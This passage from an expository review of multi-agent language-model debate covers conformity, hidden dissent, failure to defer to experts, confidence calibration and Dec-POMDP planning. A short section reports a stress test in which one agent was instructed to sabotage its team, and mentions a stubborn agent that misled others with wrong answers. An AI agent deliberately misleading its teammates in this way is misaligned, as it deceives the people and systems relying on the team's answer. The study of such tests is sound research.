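In these puzzles, agents that began a round in a correct majority ended it with the right answer more than 97% of the time. Agents in a wrong majority recovered much less often. Gemini-2.5-Flash corrected itself in 34.4% of cases, but the weaker Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6% in one team. Agents in the minority were more likely to keep a correct answer than to correct a wrong one. Agents rarely reversed a wrong majority, but this was the kind of change most strongly associated with a better final answer.

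Wynn and colleagues found that debate often made teams of agents less accurate. They tested ten three-agent teams drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three benchmarks. Debate produced lower accuracy than a vote on the agents' first answers in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on common-sense questions. Many of the drops were small, but a team of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40% to 28% on a general-knowledge test. More answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Agents were most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent agreed with it, and some that kept theirs in the first round gave it up in the second.

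An agent may change its answer because it is conforming to the others, or simply because it was asked to think again. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions and disagreed on roughly one thousand. Each agent answered those again under three separate conditions: thinking alone, seeing the others' answers, and seeing their answers with reasoning.

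Agents changed 37.0% of their answers after thinking again on their own. Among agents that kept their answer when alone, 29.3% switched to another agent's answer when they saw the others' answers without any reasons, which Hao et al. call strict conformity. Others kept their answer at that stage but switched to another agent's after reading the reasoning.

| What led to the change | Changes | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
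|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking again alone | 1,923 | 23.5% | 37.8% | 38.7% |
| Seeing colleagues' answers | 960 | 30.7% | 36.4% | 32.9% |
| Reading their reasoning | 487 | 34.1% | 30.0% | 35.9% |

Persuasion therefore wasn't clearly better than conformity. The last row covers only agents that had already resisted the bare answers, so it doesn't show that reading reasoning is harmful overall. On the disputed questions, agents were right 45.9% of the time after reading full reasoning and 42.2% after thinking alone. But this gain didn't improve the majority vote, which was right on 77.35% of all 4,900 questions in both conditions. Compared with thinking alone, full reasoning corrected 107 majority answers and made another 107 wrong, while using 57% more tokens.

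A single correct colleague rarely has much effect. In another test, Hao et al. chose the answers that each agent saw from four colleagues. Agents were right 5.6% of the time when none of the four was right, 14.0% when one was, 61.2% when two were, and 89.2% when three were. If the same pattern held in the outage, the agent that learned about a second log and switched to "database" would usually fail to persuade the others by argument alone.

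A plausible argument can also spread a mistake. In cases chosen because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, it accepted one colleague's wrong answer 64% of the time when the colleague simply stated it. This rose to 78% when the message contained generic text that didn't solve the problem, and to 87% when it contained a plausible but wrong argument. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a newer model, accepted the same wrong answers 20% of the time when they were simply stated, 12% with the generic text, and 37% with the wrong argument.

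### Giving in while still representing the premise

Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, examined what happens inside a model when it gives in. Their questions required an unstated intermediate fact. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, a model must first identify the country as Spain and then recall that its capital is Madrid. After an agent answered correctly, three scripted colleagues all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the agent answered again.

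Ni and Zou checked whether the original premise, "Spain", was still present in the agent's internal state as the agent began its second answer. They used the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a model's internal state makes it ready to produce. They counted the premise as present if it ranked among the top 100 tokens in a vocabulary of at least 128,000. They then subtracted the rate for an unrelated premise, so a score of 0 means the original premise appeared no more often than the unrelated one. They also ran a version in which the agent could not see its own first answer.

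| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Gave in, first answer hidden | Premise score, visible | Premise score, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The premise scores cover only agents that gave in. Many of them said the equivalent of "Rome" while still representing the equivalent of "Spain". This doesn't prove that they privately believed their first answer, because they could still see the question and could have worked out the premise again without acting on it. Ni and Zou therefore claim only that the agents represented the premise.

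Ni and Zou also pushed the model's internal state toward the premise to test whether the premise could still affect the answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, this made the original answer the most likely one in 41% of trials, compared with 8% for an unrelated premise. In Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 19% and 9%. They chose the strength of the push after seeing the results, and the method had essentially no effect on Gemma or Llama.

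A team can't simply count these hidden views instead of the stated ones. Ni and Zou let three copies of each model debate freely, then compared a vote on the stated answers with a vote on the answers the lens ranked highest. After one round, the stated vote was more accurate for all four models. For Qwen3.5-4B, the stated vote was right 76% of the time, compared with 71% for the lens vote.

How colleagues present a wrong answer may matter too. When they stated the right country but the wrong capital, the four models gave in 0%, 6%, 24% and 8% of the time, in the order of the table. When they stated a wrong country and its capital, the rates were 8%, 49%, 52% and 97%. Asking agents to state their premises might help colleagues catch a mistake in the final step, but it could also help a false premise spread. The messages differed in length and content, so this comparison is only suggestive.

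### When the team has an expert

In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested whether a team can do as well as its best member. Four agents discussed each problem for four rounds and then voted. On five difficult benchmarks of 100 questions each, the teams combined different models from a list that included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Team | Team told who the expert was | At least one member right |
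|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.0% | 76.0% | 83.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 52.0% | 51.0% | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63.0% | 75.0% | 79.0% |

The headline finding is that teams did 6.3% to 41.1% worse than their best member. These percentages compare the "Team" column with the last column, where the best member can be a different model for each question. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, the team's 28.0% is 41.1% below the last column's 47.5%. To match the last column, a team would have to know whom to trust on every question, including when a weak model guessed correctly. Compared with the best single model, the team was at most two points worse on four benchmarks and 10.5 points worse on MATH-500.

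Naming the expert for each question raised the team above the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. The team's scores were still 3.7% to 24.2% below those in the last column, so it didn't make full use of the expert. Real teams usually won't have such good information about who the expert is.

Pappu and colleagues also ran experiments in which some agents knew more than others. In one task, a team ranks 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon. When a single agent had NASA's reasoning for all the items, the team's ranking error was 79% higher than the expert's. Naming the expert didn't help, as the team's error was still 82% higher. Earlier research found that human groups match their expert's performance once they know who the expert is. These experiments used older, cheaper models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini.

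The transcripts suggest that the agents compromised when they should have deferred to the expert. In one discussion, an expert explained that a heating unit should not move up the list because the crew would be on the sunlit side of the Moon in spacesuits that control temperature. Another agent acknowledged this but still proposed moving the unit up a little. In two of the three tasks, teams did significantly worse when non-experts proposed more compromises or experts conceded more, and better when non-experts deferred. Larger teams also underperformed their expert by a wider margin.

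One of the tasks was a hidden profile based on Stasser and Titus's student election. When each agent had private facts about one candidate, the team's error was 66% higher than an expert's. Telling the team which agent knew about which candidate reduced the gap to 17%, with a standard error of about 18 points, so the remaining gap could be due to chance. But naming the experts barely helped when the evidence about the Moon items was divided among the agents, perhaps because ranking 15 items involves many more judgments. A list of who has read what may therefore help a team whose evidence is divided, but it may not be enough.

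The same habit of compromise may protect a team against sabotage. In another test, one agent received the worst possible ranking and an instruction to make the team fail, but the team's performance barely changed. No other agent had special knowledge, so the test doesn't show that a team can resist a saboteur while listening to an expert. The protection may also depend on the task, since Abedini and colleagues' stubborn agent misled the other agents on multiple-choice questions, which, unlike rankings, don't allow a compromise answer.

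### Protecting the minority

Telling agents to resist pressure has not worked well. Wynn and colleagues told agents they would receive a payoff for each right answer, but this didn't reduce changes from right to wrong, and often increased them. Hao and colleagues encouraged independent thinking in the 20% of cases where an agent seemed most likely to switch answers. Harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable effect on accuracy. Their program could predict which agents would switch, but it couldn't predict well enough which switches would be harmful.

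Choi and colleagues calculated that if agents kept their answer once they had got it right, accuracy after five rounds of debate with Qwen2.5-7B would rise from about 71% to 83%. This perfect safeguard requires an answer key, so as a practical substitute they had agents keep any answer that matched the majority. Accuracy rose to 75%, still below the 77% from voting without debate. In a hidden profile, keeping the majority's answer would protect the wrong one.

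If agents answer before seeing anyone else's response, the team has a set of independent votes. Choi and colleagues' results suggest that a team with shared evidence can often just use those votes instead of debating. If the team does debate, each agent should probably be able to see its own first answer. Hiding it raised the rate of giving in from 8% to 89% for Qwen3.5-4B, and also raised it for two of the other three models, but not for Llama. Engineers should therefore test the model they plan to use.

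When agents hold different evidence, each should privately record the facts it has before naming an answer. A first answer based on partial evidence is often wrong, and an agent that keeps seeing its first answer could become reluctant to change it. Human groups also solved far more hidden-profile tasks when they exchanged facts before stating preferences.

**Hidden identities.** Hao and colleagues list anonymity among the remedies earlier studies have examined. Anonymity could stop agents from deferring to another agent's reputation, but they could still see how many others disagreed with them. It would also conflict with naming experts, which helped on four of Pappu and colleagues' five benchmarks. A compromise would be to hide which model is speaking but show which evidence it has read, though none of these experiments tests that.

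**Overturning the vote.** Another approach takes the vote first and then checks whether the minority was right. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three models from different companies debated 1,754 questions for two rounds. They split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone dissenter was right in 25.5% of these splits. Overturning the vote only when the dissenter was right would have raised accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%.

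Their program uses 22 features of the debate to decide when to overturn a vote. These include how often agents changed their answers, whether the dissenter stood firm and offered new arguments, and how many endorsements each side's reasoning received. GPT-4o rates the arguments to produce eight of the features. A conventional machine-learning model, trained on past debates with known answers, estimates the chance that the minority is right, and the program overturns the vote if that chance is above a threshold.

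It overturned 48 votes, 39 correctly and 9 wrongly, raising accuracy by 1.71 percentage points. When GPT-4o instead read the debates and chose the answers, it made 70 correct changes and 94 wrong ones, lowering accuracy by 1.37 points. He and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each benchmark using the same predictions they scored, so the 1.71-point gain is probably too optimistic. The best single threshold for all the benchmarks, chosen the same way, raised accuracy by 1.08 points.

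The program was most reliable on school mathematics, where all 11 of its changes were correct. On a test of what pronouns refer to, it overturned only one vote. These results fit the evidence from debate training and logic puzzles that discussion helps most when agents can check an argument.

Minority Sentinel works only if at least one agent dissents, and in a hidden profile there may be no dissenter. The four outage agents would all vote for "network", so there would be no minority answer for the program to select. It could help only after one of them learned about another log and changed its answer.

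## Deciding how much weight a confident agent gets

If confidence tracks accuracy, a lone dissenter who is 99% sure deserves more attention than one who is 55% sure. The agent that has read the decisive log should be the most confident, so a team that defers to the most confident agent will use what the log shows. But if agents are just as confident without good evidence, one of them can lead the team to ignore what the others know.

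An agent's confidence is useful when it is calibrated, meaning it matches how often the agent is right, and when it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. An agent that is right 70% of the time and always says "70%" is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which of its answers to trust.

### A fifth agent

Suppose a fifth agent joins the outage team after the team has become 84% sure of "database" from the four logs. The new agent has also seen the alert, and it claims to have private evidence that favours "network" 50 to 1. If the team takes the agent at its word, this unsupported claim outweighs the four logs, raising the odds for "network" from 3/16 to 150/16, a probability of 90%.

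Suppose the team has a record of such claims. If the evidence really favoured the named fault 50 to 1 each time, about 98% of the claims would be right. In the record, only 70% are right, whichever fault occurred. The agent therefore names "network" in 70% of network faults and 30% of database faults, so its report favours "network" by 7 to 3. The odds of "network" become 3/16 × 7/3 = 7/16, and the team still favours "database", with a probability of about 70%.

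| How often such claims are right | What the claim is worth | Team's belief |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 84% database |
| 70% | 7 to 3 | 70% database |
| 84% | 16 to 3 | 50% each |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 63% network |
| 98% | 50 to 1 | 90% network |

An agent's track record has to cover each type of fault separately. An agent that always blamed the network would be right in 75% of the outages that set off the alert, but its claim would give no evidence about the cause, because it would say the same thing during a database fault.

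### What people do with a partner's confidence

In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) studied pairs of people looking for a faint visual signal. In the task, as described in the review *The role of metacognition in human social interactions*, six striped patches appeared twice, and one patch had a slightly different contrast in one of the two displays. Each person said which display contained the different patch. If the two disagreed, they discussed it and gave a joint answer.

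Pairs with similar eyesight did better than their better member alone, even when nobody told them whether their answers were right. Pairs with very different eyesight did worse than their better member alone. According to *A new measure of group decision-making efficiency*, pairs benefited only if the weaker member was at least 40% as sensitive as the stronger one.

A simple model explains this threshold. Each person's impression is the true difference in contrast plus random noise. People tell each other how strong their impression is relative to their own noise, and the pair follows the sum of the two numbers. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the members' sensitivities, the pair's sensitivity is

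(*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2

Two people with a sensitivity of 1 reach 1.41 together. If one has 1 and the other 0.2, the pair reaches only 0.85. The pair does as well as its better member when the other member's sensitivity is √2 − 1, or about 41%, of the better member's.

A strong impression from someone with poor eyesight sounds just like one from someone with good eyesight. Multiplying each person's number by their sensitivity before adding would fix this problem. The pair's sensitivity would then be √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²), which is never lower than the better member's. Reducing the fifth agent's claim from odds of 50 to 1 to odds of 7 to 3 is the same kind of correction.

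People seem to make some of this correction when they talk. *Does interaction matter?* compared discussion with the rule of adopting the more confident person's answer. The rule was as accurate as discussion when partners were about equally reliable, but less accurate when they weren't. In discussion, people took into account how credible their partner's confidence was.

They don't correct enough, however. Mahmoodi and colleagues (2015) found that people doing a similar task in Denmark, Iran and China gave a partner's opinion nearly as much weight as their own, whichever of them was better at the task. They did this even when they received explicit feedback about the difference in ability, and when they could earn money for joint accuracy. *Making better decisions in groups* adds that members of small groups also tend to match one another's expressed confidence, which makes differences in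 ability even harder to see. Teams of LLM agents can make a similar mistake by compromising with an expert even when they know who the expert is.

### Confidence rises in discussion

Language models' confidence also becomes less informative as they talk to one another. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran thousands of debates within teams of three, five or seven agents, mostly using open-weight models. The agents first answered alone, then saw one another's answers, explanations and confidence scores in later rounds.

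| | Discussions that ended right | Discussions that ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in confidence | 5.5 points | 10.5 points |
| Final confidence | 93.1% | 89.3% |

Average starting confidence, calculated by subtracting the rise from the final figure, was about 88% in discussions that ended with the right answer and 79% in those that ended with a wrong one. The gap shrank from nearly nine points to less than four by the end of the discussions. A team that wants to use confidence would probably do better to record it before the agents talk.

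Some increase in confidence is reasonable when independent agents agree, but agents that share a model or a source can become more confident without having learned anything. Agents that switched answers also became more confident on average, by 10.6 points when the discussion ended on the right answer and 7.4 points when it ended on a wrong one.

Vamosi and Forkert (2026), in *CRAwDAD*, found that both reasoning models they tested were more likely to change their answer in a debate when their opponent was more confident. The models, Qwen3-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, answered 10,112 questions about cause and effect and debated the ones they disagreed on. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the confidence score from that of the argument, so confident opponents may have argued better.

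The confidence scores were a poor guide to accuracy. At any level of difficulty, the models were generally as confident in their wrong first answers as in their right ones. An agent that defended its answer didn't become less confident after criticism, and one that changed its answer often became more confident. Debate still raised Qwen3's accuracy from 84.2% to 89.4% and DeepSeek's from 78.0% to 87.5%. In 577 cases, it corrected a first speaker that had been more than 90% sure of a wrong answer. A system that skipped the second opinion whenever the first speaker was confident could have missed these corrections.

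Asking agents for a confidence score can also make them easier to sway. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tried to talk six models out of their answers over several turns. The models gave way sooner when they had to state their confidence, although the researchers had expected them to hold out longer.

### Why models overstate their confidence

Part of the overconfidence in Vamosi and Forkert's experiment may come from the prompt, which told the first speaker to be more self-confident. But models also overstate their confidence without such instructions.

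Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the cause of overconfidence inside two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered factual questions and rated its confidence in each answer. When an answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the right one and compared the model's internal activity with each answer. They focused on questions where the model was more confident in its own wrong answer than in the right one.

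A small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, produced most of the inflated confidence. Many of the same components were involved across three sets of questions. The researchers adjusted the ten most important components while the model rated its confidence. On one set of questions, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 49 percentage points to 11 for Qwen and from 57 to 2 for Llama.

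This shows where the inflated number comes from, but not why training produced those components. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which teams using commercial models usually don't have. A smaller average gap doesn't guarantee that confidence better distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

### Correcting each agent, then the team

A team can correct an agent's confidence from outside if it knows how often the agent has been right. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, use a formula called beta calibration:

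corrected log-odds = *a* ln *p* − *b* ln(1 − *p*) + *c*

Here *p* is the agent's stated confidence, and *a*, *b* and *c* are numbers fitted to past answers. If *a* = *b* and *c* = 0, the formula multiplies the log-odds by *a*. For the fifth agent, an *a* of 0.22 would turn odds of 50 to 1 into 7 to 3. The same value would turn 10 to 1 into about 1.6 to 1, so the team wouldn't need a separate record for every level of confidence.

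Correcting each agent isn't enough to make the team's combined confidence accurate. Elahi and colleagues tested 30 pairings of models on five benchmarks. In each pair, both agents answered, read each other's reasoning and answered again. The system then combined their answers as follows:

1. It corrects all the confidence scores using past results.
2. It replaces an agent's first answer with its second only if the agent's log-odds rose by more than a fitted threshold.
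3. If the two remaining answers agree, it adds their log-odds. If they disagree, it chooses the more confident answer and subtracts the other's log-odds.
4. It multiplies the result by a discount, *w*, because the agents' answers aren't independent.

For example, if two agents give the same answer with 80% confidence, each has odds of 4 to 1. Treating them as independent gives 16 to 1, or 94%. The median discount of 0.65 reduces this to about 6 to 1, or 86%, so the two reports count as 1.3 independent ones. The fitted discount was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings. Discounting cut the average gap between the team's confidence and its accuracy from 10.0 to 5.5 percentage points with one way of measuring the agents' confidence, and from 11.2 to 6.3 with another.

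The combined confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better than the confidence of a single agent or of an ordinary debate. But the answers were only about as accurate as those of the best single agent, so the main benefit was knowing when to trust them.

Both agents in these tests saw the same question, so a discount fitted to those results would throw away evidence if applied to agents that have read separate logs.

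### Training agents to use confidence

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, trained agents to state their confidence more accurately and to make better use of other agents' stated confidence. Each agent gives an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 10. If *w* is that score converted to a probability, the reward is proportional to ln *w* for a right answer and ln(1 − *w*) for a wrong one. An agent that is right 70% of the time maximizes its average reward by reporting 70%. Reporting 99% would give it a slightly higher reward when it was right but a much lower one when it was wrong. The agents also receive a reward for reaching the right answer after reading the others' answers and scores.

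The urn model of debate shows why giving confident agents more weight could help. The same five agents each start with three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, and their expected belief in the right answer stays at 60% when all answers count equally. If each right answer adds 0.8 of a ball and each wrong one adds 0.6, that belief rises to about 63% after one round. If the wrong answers are the confident ones and the weights are reversed, it falls to about 57%. Zhu and colleagues prove that beliefs drift toward the right answer when confidence is positively correlated with accuracy, but that correlation is often missing.

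In tests with teams of five agents on six benchmarks, confidence training beat a simple vote by an average of 1.3 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.5 for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's gains were largest on the two benchmarks not used in training, at 5.0 and 6.2 points, so at least some of what the agents learned carried over to new questions.

Some of the gain may come from practice at choosing between answers. Zhu and colleagues checked this by training other agents to choose the best answer without rewarding accurate confidence. When both kinds of team started from a deliberately varied set of answers, the confidence reward added an average of 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama. The benefit was modest, and none of the agents had private evidence that confidence could have helped bring out.

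### Holding back a decision

A team can use the agents' confidence to decide when not to act, instead of correcting it. The debate system that Wang and colleagues built uses a conformal method, which sets a cutoff that the right answer's average probability reached on about 95% of past questions. On a new question, the system keeps every answer whose average probability reaches the cutoff, and it asks a person unless exactly one answer remains.

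If the new questions are like the old ones, the right answer will be among those kept at least 95% of the time. This holds even if the agents are poorly calibrated, because overconfidence lowers the cutoff. After the final round of debate, the cutoff was 26% for mathematics and 0.5% for engineering. The engineering agents had sometimes been so sure of a wrong answer that the system had to keep even an answer with an average probability of 1%.

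When all the agents agreed, the system flagged most of their wrong answers, but also 31.9% of their right ones. In law, it flagged 97.5% of these wrong answers and 95.9% of the right ones, so a person had to review almost everything. In mathematics, it flagged only 11.4% of the wrong ones.

A much simpler rule, acting only when the leading answer had an average probability of at least 95%, did about as well. It caught 79.4% of wrong agreements, compared with 81.9% for the conformal method, and held back 26.8% of right ones, fewer than the conformal method did. The conformal method adds a guarantee and a list of plausible answers for the person to consider. The guarantee holds for a round chosen in advance, but not if the system stops as soon as one answer remains.

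### Without a record of past answers

All these remedies need past questions with known answers, because an agent whose 98% confidence is justified can send exactly the same message as one whose confidence isn't. The conformal method needs at least 19 such questions to guarantee 95% coverage without keeping every possible answer. An agent's record can stop being useful when an engineer changes the model or the instructions, or when a new kind of outage appears.

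Without a record, it is usually best to ask for the evidence. If the fifth agent sends its log, the others can judge whether it favours "network" 50 to 1. Pitre and colleagues likewise recommend checking evidence instead of relying on stated confidence. In their experiments, giving agents a tool to retrieve evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that required combining several facts. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference. This suggests that better evidence helps more than additional opinions, though it doesn't directly test whether agents can catch a false claim.

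If the agent can't share its log, the others can allow for the possibility that it is only guessing. Suppose they think this is as likely as the agent being as reliable as it claims. The claim would then be right 74% of the time and worth about 2.8 to 1, leaving the team 65% sure of "database". If they thought the chance of guessing was only one in ten, the claim would be worth about 14 to 1, and the team would be 72% sure of "network". Even a small doubt greatly reduces the weight of an extreme claim, but the team's answer can depend on how large that doubt is.

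Giving every agent equal weight avoids that guess. Wang and colleagues did this, and found that giving more weight to confident agents made little difference. Equal weighting is a sensible default when agents have the same evidence and similar ability, but otherwise it repeats the mistake of the pairs that Mahmoodi and colleagues studied.

A team can also check whether its answer depends on a claim that nobody has verified. Each outage agent can calculate the result with and without the fifth agent's report, so the check needs no central planner. Here the results are 90% for "network" and 84% for "database", so the agents should ask for the evidence or a second reading of the log before acting. If both results had favoured the same fault, the agents could have acted without deciding how far to trust the fifth agent.

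## Planning actions when agents hold different beliefs

At some point the outage team has to act, perhaps by restarting the database or rerouting network traffic. The choice depends on the consequences of each action as well as on what the team believes. An 84% chance of a database fault may justify a restart that takes a minute, but not one that loses a day's orders. When several agents act at once, the result also depends on how their actions combine, so each agent has to predict what the others will do, which depends on what they have seen.

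The two-agent tiger problem, a standard example in research on planning, shows the difficulty in a small case. There is a tiger behind one of two doors and treasure behind the other, with either arrangement equally likely. Each agent can listen, wait, or open a door. Listening costs 1 point and points to the right door 85% of the time. The agents' errors are independent, and neither knows what the other heard. Suppose the team's payoffs are:

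| What the agents do | Team's payoff |
|---|---|
| Both open the treasure door | 20 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the treasure door, the other waits | 10 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other waits | −100 |
| Neither opens a door | 0 |

If each agent listens once and opens the door it believes hides the treasure, the expected payoff is

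0.85² × 20 − 0.15² × 50 − 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 × 100 = −12.2

Each agent is 85% sure it has picked the treasure door, but there is a 25.5% chance that the two agents open different doors. Even an agent that knew where the tiger was would average only 2 points by opening the treasure door while the other agent acted on a single observation.

If the agents instead tell each other what they heard and open a door only when they agree, the −100 outcome cannot occur. When they disagree, their observations cancel out, so they leave both doors shut. The expected payoff is 14.45 − 1.13 = 13.3, before subtracting the penalties for the initial listening and the messages.

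### The parts of a Dec-POMDP

The Dec-POMDP describes problems of this kind in general. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first published in 2000, define it with these parts:

| Part | In the tiger problem |
|---|---|
| The possible states of the world | The tiger is on the left or the right |
| A set of actions for each agent | Listen, wait, open left, open right |
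| The probability of each next state, given the current state and everyone's actions | Listening doesn't move the tiger |
| The probability of each combination of observations, given the new state and everyone's actions | Each agent that listens hears correctly 85% of the time |
| One reward for the whole team, given the state and everyone's actions | The payoffs above |
| A number of steps, called the horizon | How long the agents have |

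An agent's policy is a rule that gives an action for every series of observations the agent might have made. Solving the Dec-POMDP means finding the set of policies, one per agent, with the highest expected total reward.

The agents may choose these policies together. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011, first published in 2004), Goldman and Zilberstein point out that cooperating agents can usually share everything while they plan, and that the limits on communication apply once they start to act. An agent can therefore know exactly what its colleague would do after each possible observation, but it doesn't know which observation the colleague made. It needs a belief about that as well as about the tiger.

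### Why a second agent makes planning harder

An agent in the tiger problem has four actions and two possible observations at each step, which gives it 64 possible policies for two steps, 16,384 for three and about a billion for four. A pair of agents therefore has about 10¹⁸ combinations of policies for four steps.

A single planner that saw everything would have even more policies available, but it wouldn't have to compare entire policies. For each series of observations, it could work out what to believe and choose the best action for that belief. Two agents with separate observations can't divide the problem this way, because the value of one agent's action after a series of observations depends on what the other agent does after every series it might have seen.

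Bernstein and colleagues proved how hard it is to decide whether any joint policy earns at least a given total reward when the horizon is shorter than the number of states. For one agent with partial observations, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. For two or more agents, it is NEXP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. No algorithm can solve every instance of the multi-agent problem in polynomial time, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time, which is also how fast the number of policies grows.

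The proof uses a tiling puzzle, in which the task is to decide whether square tiles of certain types can cover a huge grid so that all neighbouring tiles are compatible. The environment picks two positions on the grid and shows one to each agent, and each agent names a tile for its position. The team loses a point if the two tiles couldn't belong to the same valid tiling. For example, the agents must name the same tile if they have the same position. Since neither knows the other's position, they can be sure of losing no points only if they have agreed beforehand on a valid tiling of the whole grid. Planning for two agents is therefore at least as hard as solving the puzzle, which is NEXP-complete.

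Bernstein and colleagues show that, with three or more agents, the problem is just as hard even when the agents' combined observations always reveal the true state. Goldman and Zilberstein cite a proof that finding an approximately optimal policy is also this hard in general. But these are worst-case results. Goldman and Zilberstein identify useful special classes of the problem that can be solved in polynomial time, and if the agents' tasks don't affect one another at all, each agent can plan alone.

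### When communication removes the difficulty

*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) adds messages to the model as a separate kind of action. At each step, agents observe, choose messages, update their beliefs based on the messages they receive, and then act. Messages arrive instantly and without errors. Pynadath and Tambe show that if sending messages also doesn't reduce the team's reward, the problem's complexity drops from NEXP-complete to PSPACE-complete, the same as for a single agent.

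When agents can send every observation as soon as they make it, they all have the same history and the same belief. Each can then solve the same one-agent problem, in which a single decision sets everyone's actions, and carry out its own part of the solution. This works without a central planner as long as the agents use the same method and break ties the same way. The one-agent problem is still hard, but the agents no longer have to guess what the others have seen.

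Goldman and Zilberstein agree that exchanging observations is enough for optimal control, but they find that adding communication doesn't lower the worst-case complexity of any class they study. These results are compatible because sending a message can carry a penalty in their model. If the penalty is large enough, the best plan is never to send messages, which leaves the original problem without communication. If the penalty is moderate, the agents also have to work out when a message is worth sending.

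### Planning from what everyone knows

Agents that share only some of their information can still use it to simplify planning. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, divide what each agent knows into common information, which all the agents have in a shared memory, and private information. They then imagine a coordinator that can read only the shared memory:

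1. From the shared memory, the coordinator forms a belief about the state of the world and about what each agent privately knows.
2. It gives each agent a prescription, which is a rule such as "open the left door if you heard the tiger on the right, and otherwise wait".
3. Each agent applies its prescription to its private information and acts.
4. The agents add some of their observations and actions to the shared memory, and the coordinator updates its belief.

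The coordinator is a single decision-maker with partial observations, so standard single-agent methods apply to its problem. Nayyar and colleagues prove that every strategy in the original problem has a counterpart for the coordinator with the same expected cost, and vice versa, so solving one problem solves the other. Since every agent can read the shared memory, each can do the coordinator's calculation itself, and no actual coordinator is needed.

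They illustrate the savings with two agents that share one yes-or-no observation, make one private yes-or-no observation each, and choose between two actions. Each agent has 16 strategies, so there are 256 pairs to compare. The coordinator can consider the two values of the shared observation separately. Each agent has four prescriptions for each value, so there are 16 pairs to compare per value and 32 in all.

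In the tiger problem, suppose each agent has listened once and shared nothing. A prescription tells an agent whether to wait, open the left door or open the right door after each of the two possible observations. Each agent therefore has nine prescriptions, which makes 81 pairs. In the best pair, both agents wait whatever they heard, and the payoff is 0. If both observations go into the shared memory, the coordinator can tell the agents to open a door when the observations agree, and the expected payoff is 13.3.

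The method can still require a lot of computation, because the coordinator's belief covers every combination of the agents' private histories. It helps most when agents share information often, so that little stays private.

### What a message is worth

The value of a message is the difference between the best the team can do with it and the best it can do without it. Without messages, the tiger agents do best by leaving the doors shut, which scores 0, so sharing both observations is worth 13.3. Using the −12.2 they would get by acting separately as the baseline would overstate that value as 25.5.

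The agents can also value each message separately. Suppose agent A says which door it favours and both agents plan to open it, for an expected payoff of 0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 50 = 9.5. Agent B first compares A's message with its own observation. If they match, a reply is worth nothing because it would change nothing. If they conflict, the treasure is equally likely to be behind either door, and opening one together would lose an average of 15 points. Saying "stop" avoids that loss, so it is worth 15. B should therefore object only if the two conflict and sending a message deducts fewer than 15 points.

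With this arrangement, the agents earn the full 13.3 using an average of 1.26 messages instead of 2. The chance that B will object makes A's message more valuable, so A should speak if each message reduces the reward by less than 10.6, rather than 9.5. But A has to be able to rely on B's silence. If messages sometimes get lost, silence could also mean that B's objection never arrived.

Extra time makes messages less valuable, because agents can gather more evidence instead of talking. Suppose each agent can listen twice. In a silent pair, each agent could open a door only if both of its own observations favor that door, which earns 5.7 on average after subtracting the penalty for listening. A pair that shares its observations, and listens again if they disagree, earns 14.2 before subtracting any penalty for messages, about 8.5 more than this silent plan.

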